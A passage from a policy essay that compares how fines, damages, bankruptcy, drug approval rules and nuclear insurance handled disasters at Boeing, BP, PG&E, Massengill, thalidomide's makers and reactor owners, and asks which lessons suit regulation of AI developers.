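After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX planes a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and approved 47 in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. If a plane sells for $50 million, building four fewer a month postpones $200 million of revenue each month, almost as much as the 2021 fine. The actual cost was smaller, because quality problems and a strike kept production below the cap for much of 2024.

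The cap at least gave Boeing a continuing reason to improve, since it had to pass an FAA safety review before it could increase production. It also allowed the FAA to restrain Boeing without closing its factories. But customers had to wait longer for their planes, and most could not easily switch to Airbus, Boeing's only major rival for planes of this size, which has its own long queue. In May 2026 Boeing had more than 6,200 commercial planes on order, and new buyers of a MAX would have to wait until the 2030s. A penalty that crippled the company would therefore hurt airlines and passengers too.

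The US government has further reasons to protect Boeing. It buys military aircraft from the company, and purchases of Boeing planes have featured prominently in its trade agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and South Korea, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. In 2021 HSToday reported that a conviction would bar Boeing from government contracts, but Fortune later reported, in covering the plea deal, that agencies have leeway to hire a convicted company. That may help explain why Boeing was willing to plead guilty in 2024, since it could reasonably expect the Pentagon to keep buying from it.

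Congress has also softened its own law for Boeing. The 2020 Act barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. Boeing's economic importance makes any threat to destroy the company hard to believe. Prosecutors did not list that importance among their reasons in the 2025 agreement, though, so there is no direct evidence that it decided the case.

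The FAA grounded the 737 MAX despite Boeing's importance. Airlines could keep flying older planes, other countries had already grounded the MAX, and the FAA could lift the order once Boeing had fixed the fault. Governments that depend on an AI company might similarly find it easier to suspend one dangerous model than to bankrupt its developer, as long as users had a replacement. When the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, customers could use other models. Suspending a model that hospitals and banks could not work without would be much harder, because doing so could itself cause a disaster.

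## BP and Pacific Gas and Electric: damages in the tens of billions

Boeing's two criminal fines came to 42 hours of its revenue. After deadly disasters, BP, the British oil company, and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, also received criminal fines they could easily afford. But they owed tens of billions of dollars in damages as well, far more than the maximum fine under any of the new AI laws. BP could pay, but PG&E filed for bankruptcy, and many people who had lost their homes in its fires received less than they were owed.

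### What Deepwater Horizon cost BP

On 20 April 2010 an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the drilling rig, Deepwater Horizon, and more than three million barrels of oil flowed into the sea over nearly three months.

The disaster had cost BP about $65 billion by January 2018, according to Marine Technology News' *BP Deepwater Horizon Costs Balloon to $65 Billion* (2018). BP's annual report for 2016 breaks down the costs, which then totaled $62.6 billion. The table compares these costs with BP's 2009 revenue of about $239 billion.

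| Cost to the end of 2016 | Amount | Time BP needed to take it in |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the leak and cleaning up | $14.3 billion | 22 days |
| Litigation and claims | $39.1 billion | 60 days |
| Environmental damage | $8.5 billion | 13 days |
| Clean Water Act penalty | $4.1 billion | 6 days |
| Other costs and interest | $2.2 billion | 3 days |
| Less payments from BP's partners and contractors | –$5.7 billion | –9 days |
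| Total | $62.6 billion | 95 days |

Besides private claims, the largest item includes up to $5.9 billion for the economic losses of state and local governments and, it seems, BP's settlements with criminal prosecutors and the SEC. Without these, roughly $29 billion remains for businesses, individuals, shareholders and legal costs.

BP pleaded guilty in January 2013 to 14 criminal counts, including 11 of manslaughter, and agreed to pay $4 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty* shows that $2.4 billion of this went to restoring the Gulf and $350 million to preventing and responding to spills. Only $1.26 billion was a criminal fine, according to the ABA Journal's *BP Says It Will Pay $4.5B*.

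The civil settlement of 2015 was worth up to $20.8 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* lists a $5.5 billion penalty under the Clean Water Act, up to $8.8 billion for damage to nature, $5.9 billion for state and local governments, and $600 million for other claims. The criminal fine, the Clean Water Act penalty and $525 million for the SEC add up to about $7.3 billion in fines, or 11% of the $65 billion total. The criminal fine alone was 2% of the total and equal to what BP took in every 46 hours.

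BP had five years to pay its $4 billion criminal settlement, and it had earned $5.5 billion in its most recent quarter, according to MPR News' *BP to pay $4.5 billion in oil spill settlement* (2012). At that rate, the settlement equaled less than ten weeks' profit, though Sarah Vance, the judge who sentenced BP, thought the company would feel its full force.

The Clean Water Act penalty was larger because it depends on the size of the spill. A company owes up to $1,100 per barrel, or up to $4,300 if it was grossly negligent. Judge Carl Barbier ruled in September 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent, and he later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, which made the maximum penalty $13.7 billion. The government settled for 40% of that, or $5.5 billion, and gave BP 15 years to pay, so BP valued the penalty at only about $4.1 billion in its accounts. The $5.5 billion was still more than four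 times the criminal fine. None of the American AI laws has a fine that grows with the harm in this way.

The spill also reduced BP's taxes. BP (2016) estimated that the spill cost it $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax, so governments in effect bore the other $17.6 billion. Companies can usually deduct the cost of precautions too, which limits how much the tax savings weaken deterrence.

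BP could not have known in advance how much it would owe. In early 2011, it estimated about $41 billion. In 2017, it was still settling claims for around seven times what it had expected to pay for them.

### The $75 million cap

BP could have tried to avoid most of the damages. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company responsible for an offshore well is strictly liable for a spill and must pay the full cost of cleanup. But in 2010 the Act capped its liability for other damages, including lost income and harm to nature, at $75 million. The government had not adjusted that figure for inflation since Congress set it in 1990.

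According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*, a company loses the cap on its liability if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the violation of a federal safety rule caused the spill. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or cooperate with the response.

A cap on damages can weaken deterrence even for a company with plenty of money. If a company is sure it would owe no more than $75 million, a precaution that makes a disaster one percentage point less likely saves it at most $750,000 in expected damages, however much harm the disaster would do.

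In court on 15 October 2010, a lawyer for BP did not deny that the company might use the liability cap. A lawyer for the victims replied that they were "shocked" because they thought BP had already waived it, according to Courthouse News. Within days BP (2010) told the court that it was waiving the cap, had already paid claims totalling many times the limit, and would pay all legitimate claims.

BP had several reasons to waive the cap. Claims Journal (2010) reports that it had already set up a $20 billion compensation fund under pressure from the Obama administration. BP also needed the government's permission to keep drilling in the Gulf. The cap might not have protected it for long, although BP denied in the same filing that it had been grossly negligent. The waiver therefore probably cost BP much less than the tens of billions it went on to pay.

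Victims would have been much worse off if BP had relied on the cap. They would have had to prove that it did not apply, and Barbier did not rule on gross negligence until more than four years after the blowout. A public fund financed by a tax on oil covers costs above a company's limit, but it could spend only $1 billion on any one spill. BP would still have had to pay for the clean-up, and some victims might have won damages under other laws. But a fisherman who lost a season's income might have gone out of business before a court decided.

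Congress still hasn't abolished the cap. The House of Representatives passed a bill to remove it in July 2010, but the Senate did not. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023) raised it to $167.8 million, only to adjust for inflation.

The best argument for a cap is that most spills are small, and unlimited liability might leave offshore drilling to a few giant companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people may think a system able to withstand a catastrophe would cost more than it is worth. However, the existing system does not ensure that a company that causes a catastrophe can pay for it. In 2011, the most an offshore driller had to show it could cover was $150 million, even if the worst spill from its well could exceed 105,000 barrels. BP spilled about 30 times that many barrels, and the victims were lucky that it was rich enough to pay.

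### What changed in offshore drilling

The government also restricted companies that had nothing to do with the blowout. In May 2010 the Interior Department suspended most deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order in June, but the department issued a new one in July and lifted it in October. The moratorium reduced the chance of a second blowout while investigators looked for the cause of the first. It also cost careful drilling companies and their workers money, and BP set aside $100 million for rig workers who had lost income.

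The department then broke up its own regulator, the Minerals Management Service. The agency both enforced safety rules and collected the government's share of oil revenue, so it had a reason to favour more drilling. Since 2011, separate agencies have handled leasing, safety and revenue.

Regulators did not issue the main new safety rule until April 2016. It covered well design and the testing of blowout preventers, the sets of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. In 2019 the Trump administration revised 68 of the rule's 342 provisions. One change let companies use independent inspectors the government had not approved. The Biden administration tightened parts of the rule in 2023.

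In 2010, four of BP's competitors committed $1 billion to a new company that would build equipment for containing a deepwater blowout. New drilling rules gave them a reason to do this, but they had also seen what an uncontrolled well was costing BP.

### Whether the threat of liability made BP careful

BP's losses were large enough to hurt its owners badly. The $65 billion was almost four times its 2009 profit. BP's shares lost more than half their value in ten weeks. The company stopped paying dividends for three quarters and sold tens of billions of dollars of assets, and its chief executive, Tony Hayward, left. From November 2012 until March 2014, the government barred BP from new federal contracts, including drilling leases.

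Some evidence suggests that BP became safer. Its most serious safety incidents fell from 28 in 2014 to 16 in 2016, and the company reported a five-year decline in them. But BP counted these incidents itself, and it had sold many facilities where they might have happened. Its count of leaks also rose from 235 to 275 in 2016, partly because of harsh winter weather.

BP also faced the threat of liability before the blowout, and it was not enough to prevent it. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A BP subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony over the explosion and was still on probation when Deepwater Horizon exploded. BP also bought little insurance unless a law or contract required it, so few insurers had a reason to inspect its wells.

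A much larger penalty might not have helped. Before the blowout, BP sent home a crew that could have tested the cement meant to seal the well. Congressional investigators put the cost of the test at about $128,000. If it had also used half a day of the rig's time, at roughly $1 million a day, the total would have been about $630,000. That was worth paying if the test lowered the chance of a $65 billion loss by even one in 100,000. The test might have missed the fault, but BP already had ample financial reason to run it.

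BP admitted that its two supervisors on the rig saw clear signs of oil and gas entering the well and did not take obvious steps to prevent the blowout. They were risking their own lives, so they probably misjudged the danger rather than accepting it to save the company money. A penalty on the company can prevent such mistakes only indirectly, by giving it a reason to train and supervise its staff better.

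Prosecutors charged both supervisors with manslaughter and a former executive, David Rainey, with obstructing Congress, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*. They dropped the manslaughter charges in 2015. One supervisor, Donald Vidrine, pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted the other, Robert Kaluza, of the same offence.

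Rainey did not go to prison either. A judge dismissed the charge that he had obstructed Congress, and a jury acquitted him of lying to investigators. BP had publicly estimated the leak at 5,000 barrels a day, and it admitted that a senior executive had manipulated its internal estimates. Government and independent scientists later put the leak at more than 60,000 barrels a day. No individual has been convicted of manslaughter for the deaths of the 11 men, although BP has.

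### PG&E from San Bruno to the Camp Fire

PG&E had already been punished for one disaster when its deadliest one occurred. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. California's utility regulator imposed a $1.6 billion penalty in 2015, over half of it for pipeline safety work. In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of five safety violations and of obstructing the investigation.

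Prosecutors had said the criminal fine could be as high as $562 million, based on what PG&E had saved or gained by breaking the rules. They dropped this claim while the jury was deliberating, and in January 2017 the court fined PG&E $3 million. It also put the company on probation for five years and appointed an outside monitor.

PG&E was less than two years into its probation when a hook broke on one of its transmission towers in November 2018. The power line fell and set fire to dry grass, as Security Management's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths* describes. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people. It also destroyed nearly 14,000 homes in and around Paradise, according to KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire*.

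In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of illegally starting a fire. It paid the maximum fine of $3.48 million, plus $500,000 for the investigation. The fine was about $41,000 per manslaughter count, and PG&E took in about that much revenue, $3.48 million, every two hours in 2018. Prosecutors agreed not to bring further charges under the deal, which disappointed some utility watchdogs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E pleads guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over Camp fire* (2020).

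Probation gave the federal courts more influence over PG&E than the fine did. Judge William Alsup, who supervised the probation, ordered the company to clear more trees from around its power lines and barred it from paying dividends until it complied with the law. But he had no power to extend the probation, and when it ended in January 2022, he called PG&E "a continuing menace to California". By his count, the company had started at least 31 wildfires during the five years of probation, killing 113 people.

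### How bankruptcy limited what PG&E paid

California courts hold utilities strictly liable for property damage from fires that their equipment starts. PG&E estimated that it might owe $30 billion for the fires of 2017 and 2018. The day before the Camp Fire, its shares were worth about $25 billion. By mid-January 2019 they were worth about $4 billion, and the company filed for bankruptcy at the end of that month.

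The filing paused lawsuits against PG&E and brought its debts into a single proceeding. A company in this kind of bankruptcy proposes a plan for how much each group of creditors will receive. If a judge approves the plan, the company stays in business and no longer owes most of its old debts. Its shareholders may lose their shares, but they do not have to pay the remaining debts themselves. Bankruptcy thus sets the practical limit on what a judgment-proof company can lose.

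PG&E's plan provided $25.5 billion for wildfire claims. Of this, $13.5 billion went to a trust for victims, $11 billion to insurers and investors who had bought insurers' claims, and $1 billion to local governments. PG&E could promise more than its shares had been worth because lenders and new investors expected its customers to keep paying their bills for decades. The old shareholders still owned part of the company afterwards, but a smaller part than before.

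The victims' trust was nearly 4,000 times the criminal fine, but half of it was to be paid in PG&E shares. The shares were worth well under the promised $6.75 billion when the company left bankruptcy in July 2020. The trust waited for the price to recover and finished selling them in 2023. Victims received roughly 70% of what the trust had decided they were owed, and many waited years for it.

Paying victims in shares also gave them a reason to want PG&E to do well, because anything that hurt the company while the trust held its shares, including a heavier penalty, could have reduced their compensation. A fine on a bankrupt company can also take money from the people the company harmed. In 2020 the state regulator set a $200 million fine for the fires and permanently suspended it.

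A smaller company can become insolvent much sooner. In July 2013 a runaway train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people and destroying much of the town centre. The railway, Montreal, Maine and Atlantic, had about C$25 million of liability insurance. That was roughly C$530,000 for each person killed, with nothing left for the clean-up. The railway filed for bankruptcy within five weeks. Victims and other creditors eventually shared more than C$400 million, mostly because about two dozen other companies, including oil suppliers, contributed in exchange for protection from lawsuits. The railway's owners had only a small financial stake in avoiding a disaster of that size. A jury acquitted the three employees charged with criminal negligence.

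### Why California kept the company running

PG&E supplies gas or electricity to about 16 million people, who could not easily switch to another company. Governor Newsom threatened a state takeover, but in July 2019 he signed a law creating a wildfire fund of about $21 billion. Utilities' shareholders were to provide half the money and their customers half. To join, PG&E had to resolve its bankruptcy by the end of June 2020.

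The fund pays for claims above the first $1 billion that a utility faces in a year. A utility that acted reasonably does not have to repay the fund. Otherwise, it must repay the money, but its repayments over three years are usually capped at 20% of its shareholders' investment in its power lines. The cap does not apply if the utility consciously disregarded people's safety. To get this protection, a utility needs an annual safety certificate from the state, which requires an approved fire prevention plan and executive pay that depends partly on safety.

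The fund should pay future victims more quickly and make another bankruptcy less likely. But it brings back much of the problem with the oil cap, because careless utilities can leave others to pay for the worst fires. In 2025 a deadly fire near Los Angeles, which another utility's equipment may have started, threatened to drain the fund, and legislators then agreed to add $18 billion.

Liability has made PG&E more careful about leaving the power on in high winds. The day before the Camp Fire, it warned customers near Paradise that it might cut their power because of the wind, but it didn't. In October 2019, while bankrupt, it cut power to more than two million people during dangerous winds. This probably prevented some fires, but PG&E's customers bore most of the harm, from spoiled food to medical equipment that stopped working. The threat of damages can make a company choose the precautions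 that are cheapest for itself, even if others would be better for society overall.

### What an AI developer could pay

OpenAI could probably pay for a disaster as costly as Deepwater Horizon, but not for one much larger. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The table compares that valuation with the cost of several disasters. The last column assumes that OpenAI loses the same share of its value as PG&E did between the Camp Fire and mid-January 2019, leaving it worth about $245 billion.

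| Cost of the disaster | Compared with $1.4 trillion | Compared with $245 billion |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E's estimated fire liability, $30 billion | 2% | 12% |
| Deepwater Horizon, $65 billion | 5% | 27% |
| Chernobyl, by Russell's estimate, $1 trillion | 71% | 4 times as much |
| COVID-19 in the United States, $16 trillion | 11 times as much | 65 times as much |

These percentages probably make OpenAI look financially safer than it is, because it would still have to raise the cash, and $65 billion is nearly a year of its reported revenue. BP could raise cash by selling oil fields, which were as useful to a buyer after the blowout as before. OpenAI's most valuable assets include its models, and few buyers would want a model that had just caused deaths.

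Google's parent, Alphabet, has large advertising profits and could pay much more than a young company with an equally dangerous model. But a parent company does not automatically have to pay its subsidiary's debts. In the 2015 settlement, the government had BP's parent company guarantee the payments, although a subsidiary had drilled the well. Without such a guarantee, an AI company could limit what it pays by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

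If OpenAI went bankrupt while its customers relied on it as Californians rely on PG&E, a court would have strong reasons to keep its systems running and let it earn money to pay the disaster's victims. If those victims received shares, as PG&E's did, they would have a financial interest in OpenAI selling more AI quickly, even if rushing had caused the disaster.

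## Two drug disasters and the rule of approval before sale

BP and PG&E had their worst disasters after being punished for earlier ones. American drug law gives better reason to think that fines and new laws could be enough for AI companies. In 1937, a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. Its maker paid a trivial fine, but Congress then barred companies from selling new drugs without first giving the government evidence that they were safe. A generation later, that law kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market.

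### A poison sold as a medicine

Doctors had used sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, safely for some time as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted it as a liquid. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous, and sent out 633 shipments. "Elixir Sulfanilamide" killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

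A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. But it was legal to sell an untested drug, or even a poisonous one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

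The company's first telegrams asked customers to return the drug but didn't mention that it could kill people. The FDA insisted on a stronger warning and sent almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They and local officials recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. The other six gallons or so caused all the deaths. At the same rate, the recovered medicine could have killed about 4,000 more people.

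Massengill's owner said of the deaths, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." He pleaded guilty to adulteration and misbranding, charges that did not depend on anyone having died. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* puts the fine at $26,000, the legal maximum, or about $250 per death. The official notice, FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, records $9,300, apparently part of the total. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* reports that the company also paid more than half a million dollars in claims, or roughly $5,000 per death.

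A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*. The public outcry led Congress to pass it, with an added section on new drugs. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the last death. Manufacturers now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling.

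### How Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 and promoted it as safe for pregnant women. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. It was her second application, and her supervisors expected it to be easy, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

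The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) says that the law let the FDA refuse a drug if the application did not adequately demonstrate its safety. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says instead that Kelsey had to prove the drug unsafe to refuse it, but Peltzman's account fits better with what she did. She noticed that Merrell relied on testimonials instead of clinical data, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. She told the company that its application was incomplete, and each time it resubmitted, the 60 days started again.

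Merrell pressed her with phone calls, letters and visits. In May 1961 she wrote to the company that it apparently knew of evidence of nerve damage and had not been forthright about it. Merrell's representative thought the letter "slightly libelous", according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

Merrell was still waiting for approval in November 1961, when Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in West Germany after doctors linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. The drug harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, perhaps half of them in West Germany. The usual count for the United States is 17. Grünenthal had sold the drug in West Germany for four years, and the United States had about three times as many people, so even one year of American sales could have harmed thousands of babies.

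Critics writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, point out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide when news of the birth defects arrived, and might eventually have approved it. They quote two drug researchers who doubt that even the stricter 1962 law would have kept the drug off the US market, since animal tests would have exposed the danger only in the right strain of rodent. This is a fair objection to the idea that Kelsey's review detected the birth defects. The review delayed approval, and during the delay the harm became apparent in other countries. A regulator cannot rely on delay for protection if every country waits, or if the first accident abroad is a catastrophe that crosses borders.

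The law also depended on companies to report their evidence honestly. In 1960 Merrell won clearance for MER/29, a cholesterol drug, by submitting falsified animal data, and the drug gave some patients cataracts.

Thalidomide's victims elsewhere had to rely mostly on compensation, which came late and covered only part of their losses. The criminal trial of Grünenthal's managers ended in 1970 without a verdict, after the company agreed to pay 100 million marks into a fund. The money ran out in 1997, and German taxpayers have since paid most of the victims' pensions. In Britain, the drug's distributor settled the first claims in 1968 for 40% of what the children might have won in court. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that Spanish victims had sued too late.

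### Why approval is a stronger incentive than a fine

Congress tightened the law in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, get FDA approval before selling it, and submit plans for human trials. The table compares the three drug laws with California's SB 53.

| Law | What a regulator must accept before sale or release | What happens if the regulator does nothing |
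|---|---|---|
| Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Nothing | The drug stays on sale |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Evidence of safety | The company may sell after 60 days |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | The company may not sell |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Nothing | The developer may release the model |

Under the 1906 law, the FDA could act against a dangerous drug only after the company had sold it, someone had identified it as the cause of harm, and the agency had found a violation such as a misleading name. If any of these steps failed, the company kept selling. After 1962, the company had to test the drug, submit the results and wait for approval before selling it. The FDA could refuse if the evidence was poor, without having to prove that the drug had hurt anyone. Selling without approval was itself illegal, and much easier to prove than carelessness.

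Requiring approval before sale makes a precaution more valuable to the developer. In the earlier example, a $2 billion fine was far too small to make an AI developer buy a $500 million precaution. Suppose instead that a regulator would not approve a model without the precaution, and that the model would bring in $10 billion a year. The developer would lose more revenue from a 19-day delay than it would spend on the precaution. It would buy the precaution even if its managers thought a disaster was impossible, or if the company could never pay the victims.

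Approval also gives companies more reason to produce evidence. An AI developer that fails to report an incident under SB 53 risks only a small fine, whereas a drug company that submits too little evidence cannot sell its product. Drug companies may still hide bad results, as Merrell did with MER/29, so the regulator needs penalties for lying and staff who can recognise a suspicious application.

### What the 1962 law cost

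Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments did patients more harm than good. He counted new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient that no company had sold before. Their number fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

To estimate how much of this fall the law caused, he modelled drug introductions before 1962 using the growth of prescriptions and of spending on doctors. He then used the model to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced afterwards under the old law. It predicted about 41 a year, about 25 more than the actual number, so he attributed that whole gap to the amendments.

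Peltzman reasoned that if most of the lost drugs had been useless, demand for new drugs before 1962 should have dropped as doctors learned from experience, and it did not drop much. He also looked at expert opinion, which was mixed. California's list of medicines for patients on public assistance included 43% of the drugs introduced in 1946–62, but only 29% of those from 1964–70. The American Medical Association's evaluations were more favorable to the law. On his deliberately harsh reading, the share of ineffective drugs fell from 10% to 2%. He still thought the money saved on bad drugs was small compared with the value of the good ones lost, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

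FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt defended the agency by saying that the number of truly important new drugs had remained fairly steady. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas answer in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that most academic lists of important drugs show a decline.

Their more serious objection is that Peltzman's model attributes to the law the effects of everything else that changed after 1962. Researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries, and safety tests were becoming more elaborate anyway. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies so much that they would have tried fewer new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

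Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate these causes, because its companies had access to the same science and had been through the same scare but faced looser rules until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They concluded that regulation had multiplied the cost of a new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which explained more than a third of the total increase. They designed their method to err on the low side. Peltzman therefore probably exaggerated the law's effect, but he was right that it was large.

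He set drug safety aside in this paper, so his estimates leave out most of what a safety rule is meant to achieve. He did write that a fuller analysis of unusually harmful and beneficial drugs made the law look worse. His baseline was also a period when the 1938 Act already required evidence of safety and companies were introducing more than 40 new drugs a year. His findings are therefore evidence against the additional requirements of 1962, but little evidence against the older rule that had held back thalidomide.

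### Which conditions hold for AI

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars now commonly explain new regulation as a response to crises, tragedies or scandals. But a tragedy is not always enough to produce a new law. Congress failed to pass a federal privacy law after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example. It had unusual advantages in the two drug cases.

Congress had bills ready both times. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and exaggerated claims since 1959, and Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed the 1962 law without thalidomide. Having a bill ready also influenced what Congress passed. The law required proof that drugs were effective, which did not address the problem with thalidomide, because it worked as a sedative. After an AI disaster, legislators could return to the original RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably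 risky releases, or to proposals for licensing models. But most of the AI laws already passed concern documents and reports, and the easiest step might be to ask for more of them.

The public could also identify the drugs' victims. The American Medical Association's laboratory found the poison within days of the first reports about the elixir, and a mother wrote to Roosevelt about her daughter's death. Thalidomide caused rare and visible injuries. An AI-assisted pathogen or a chatbot linked to a suicide could also have identifiable victims, but investigators might struggle to show what the AI contributed.

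Testing is a harder problem. A regulator in 1938 could ask for animal tests that would certainly have shown that the elixir was poisonous. Tests can also reveal some dangerous abilities in an AI model, as they did with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable 5, but they are much less able to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability or will behave well once millions of people use it. A developer can also retrain a model or give it new tools after approval, whereas a drug's chemical formula stays the same. An approval rule would at least make this uncertainty count against release, but a regulator with no reliable test would have to choose between blocking almost everything and approving models on weak evidence.

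Approval before sale also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Drug law once had a similar gap. Before 1962, trials on people were exempt from the approval rule and in practice unsupervised, according to another Cato Institute article. While Kelsey was withholding approval of thalidomide, Merrell gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what the company called trials, and nearly 20,000 patients took it. In a memoir on the FDA's website, Kelsey also recalled that two volunteers had died in an earlier drug study in South Dakota. She thought their deaths had shown the need to control experimental drugs.

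The 1962 law made companies submit animal results and a plan before testing a drug on people, and it let the FDA change or stop a trial. An AI law could similarly require approval before a developer trains a very capable model or gives it tools for hacking. SB 1047 would have gone part of the way by requiring a safety protocol before training. The need may be greater for AI. A drug trial mostly endangers its participants, and the 1962 law generally required their consent, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

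Such a rule would be more burdensome than approval before release, since regulators would have to supervise work inside the companies and could delay research that turned out to be harmless. Peltzman's criticism is therefore more relevant to AI than it first appears. The 1938 rule, which seems to have reduced innovation little, applied only to sales, while the restrictions on testing that AI would need are closer to those of 1962.

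## Nuclear accidents and compulsory insurance

Requiring approval before sale does not compensate victims if the regulator approves something dangerous. American nuclear law provides for both approval and compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license a reactor before it can run, and Congress decided in advance who would pay if a licensed reactor released radiation. Reactor owners must carry insurance, and they all contribute to the cost of an accident under a shared bill. One detailed proposal for AI copies much of this system.

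### Who pays after an American accident

In the 1950s, utilities did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and any victims would need someone who could pay. Congress addressed both concerns in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a reactor's owner must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove it was careless. In return, the Act caps the total the industry must pay.

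Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers currently offer. If the damage is greater, the owners of all large reactors in the country split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the cap is about $16.3 billion, including the site's own insurance. The table shows how the cost of a $30 billion accident at one reactor would be divided.

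| Who pays | Amount | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The site's private insurer | $500 million | 2% |
| Owners of all 95 reactors, $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion | 50% |
| The same owners, through the 5% surcharge | $750 million | 2.5% |
| Whoever Congress chooses | $13.7 billion | 46% |

The Act provides no source for the last $13.7 billion. Congress could tax the industry, spend public money, or leave victims compensated for only part of their losses. Collecting the owners' full share would also take more than six years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

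The owner of the reactor that failed pays no more per reactor than any other owner. If it had only one reactor, it would owe $165.9 million, or 0.6% of the damage. A precaution that made the accident one percentage point less likely would be worth $300 million to the public. It would save this owner less than $1.7 million in expected payments, and save the owners of the other 94 reactors about $156 million between them. The owner does have another strong reason to be careful, since an accident could destroy its reactor.

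### How the industry began to police itself

On 28 March 1979, part of the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, within the $140 million of private cover then available as the first layer of insurance. No American accident has yet exceeded that layer.

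The accident frightened the industry more than these payments suggest, because the public and regulators turned against nuclear power as a whole. Owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", in the words of the scholar Joseph Rees. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and collects best practices. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections affect what NEIL charges.

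The NRC requires each site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up the plant itself, and NEIL is currently the only company that sells it. Plant owners therefore have little choice about joining INPO. Because NEIL is a mutual, they also pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to want strict inspections at the others' plants.

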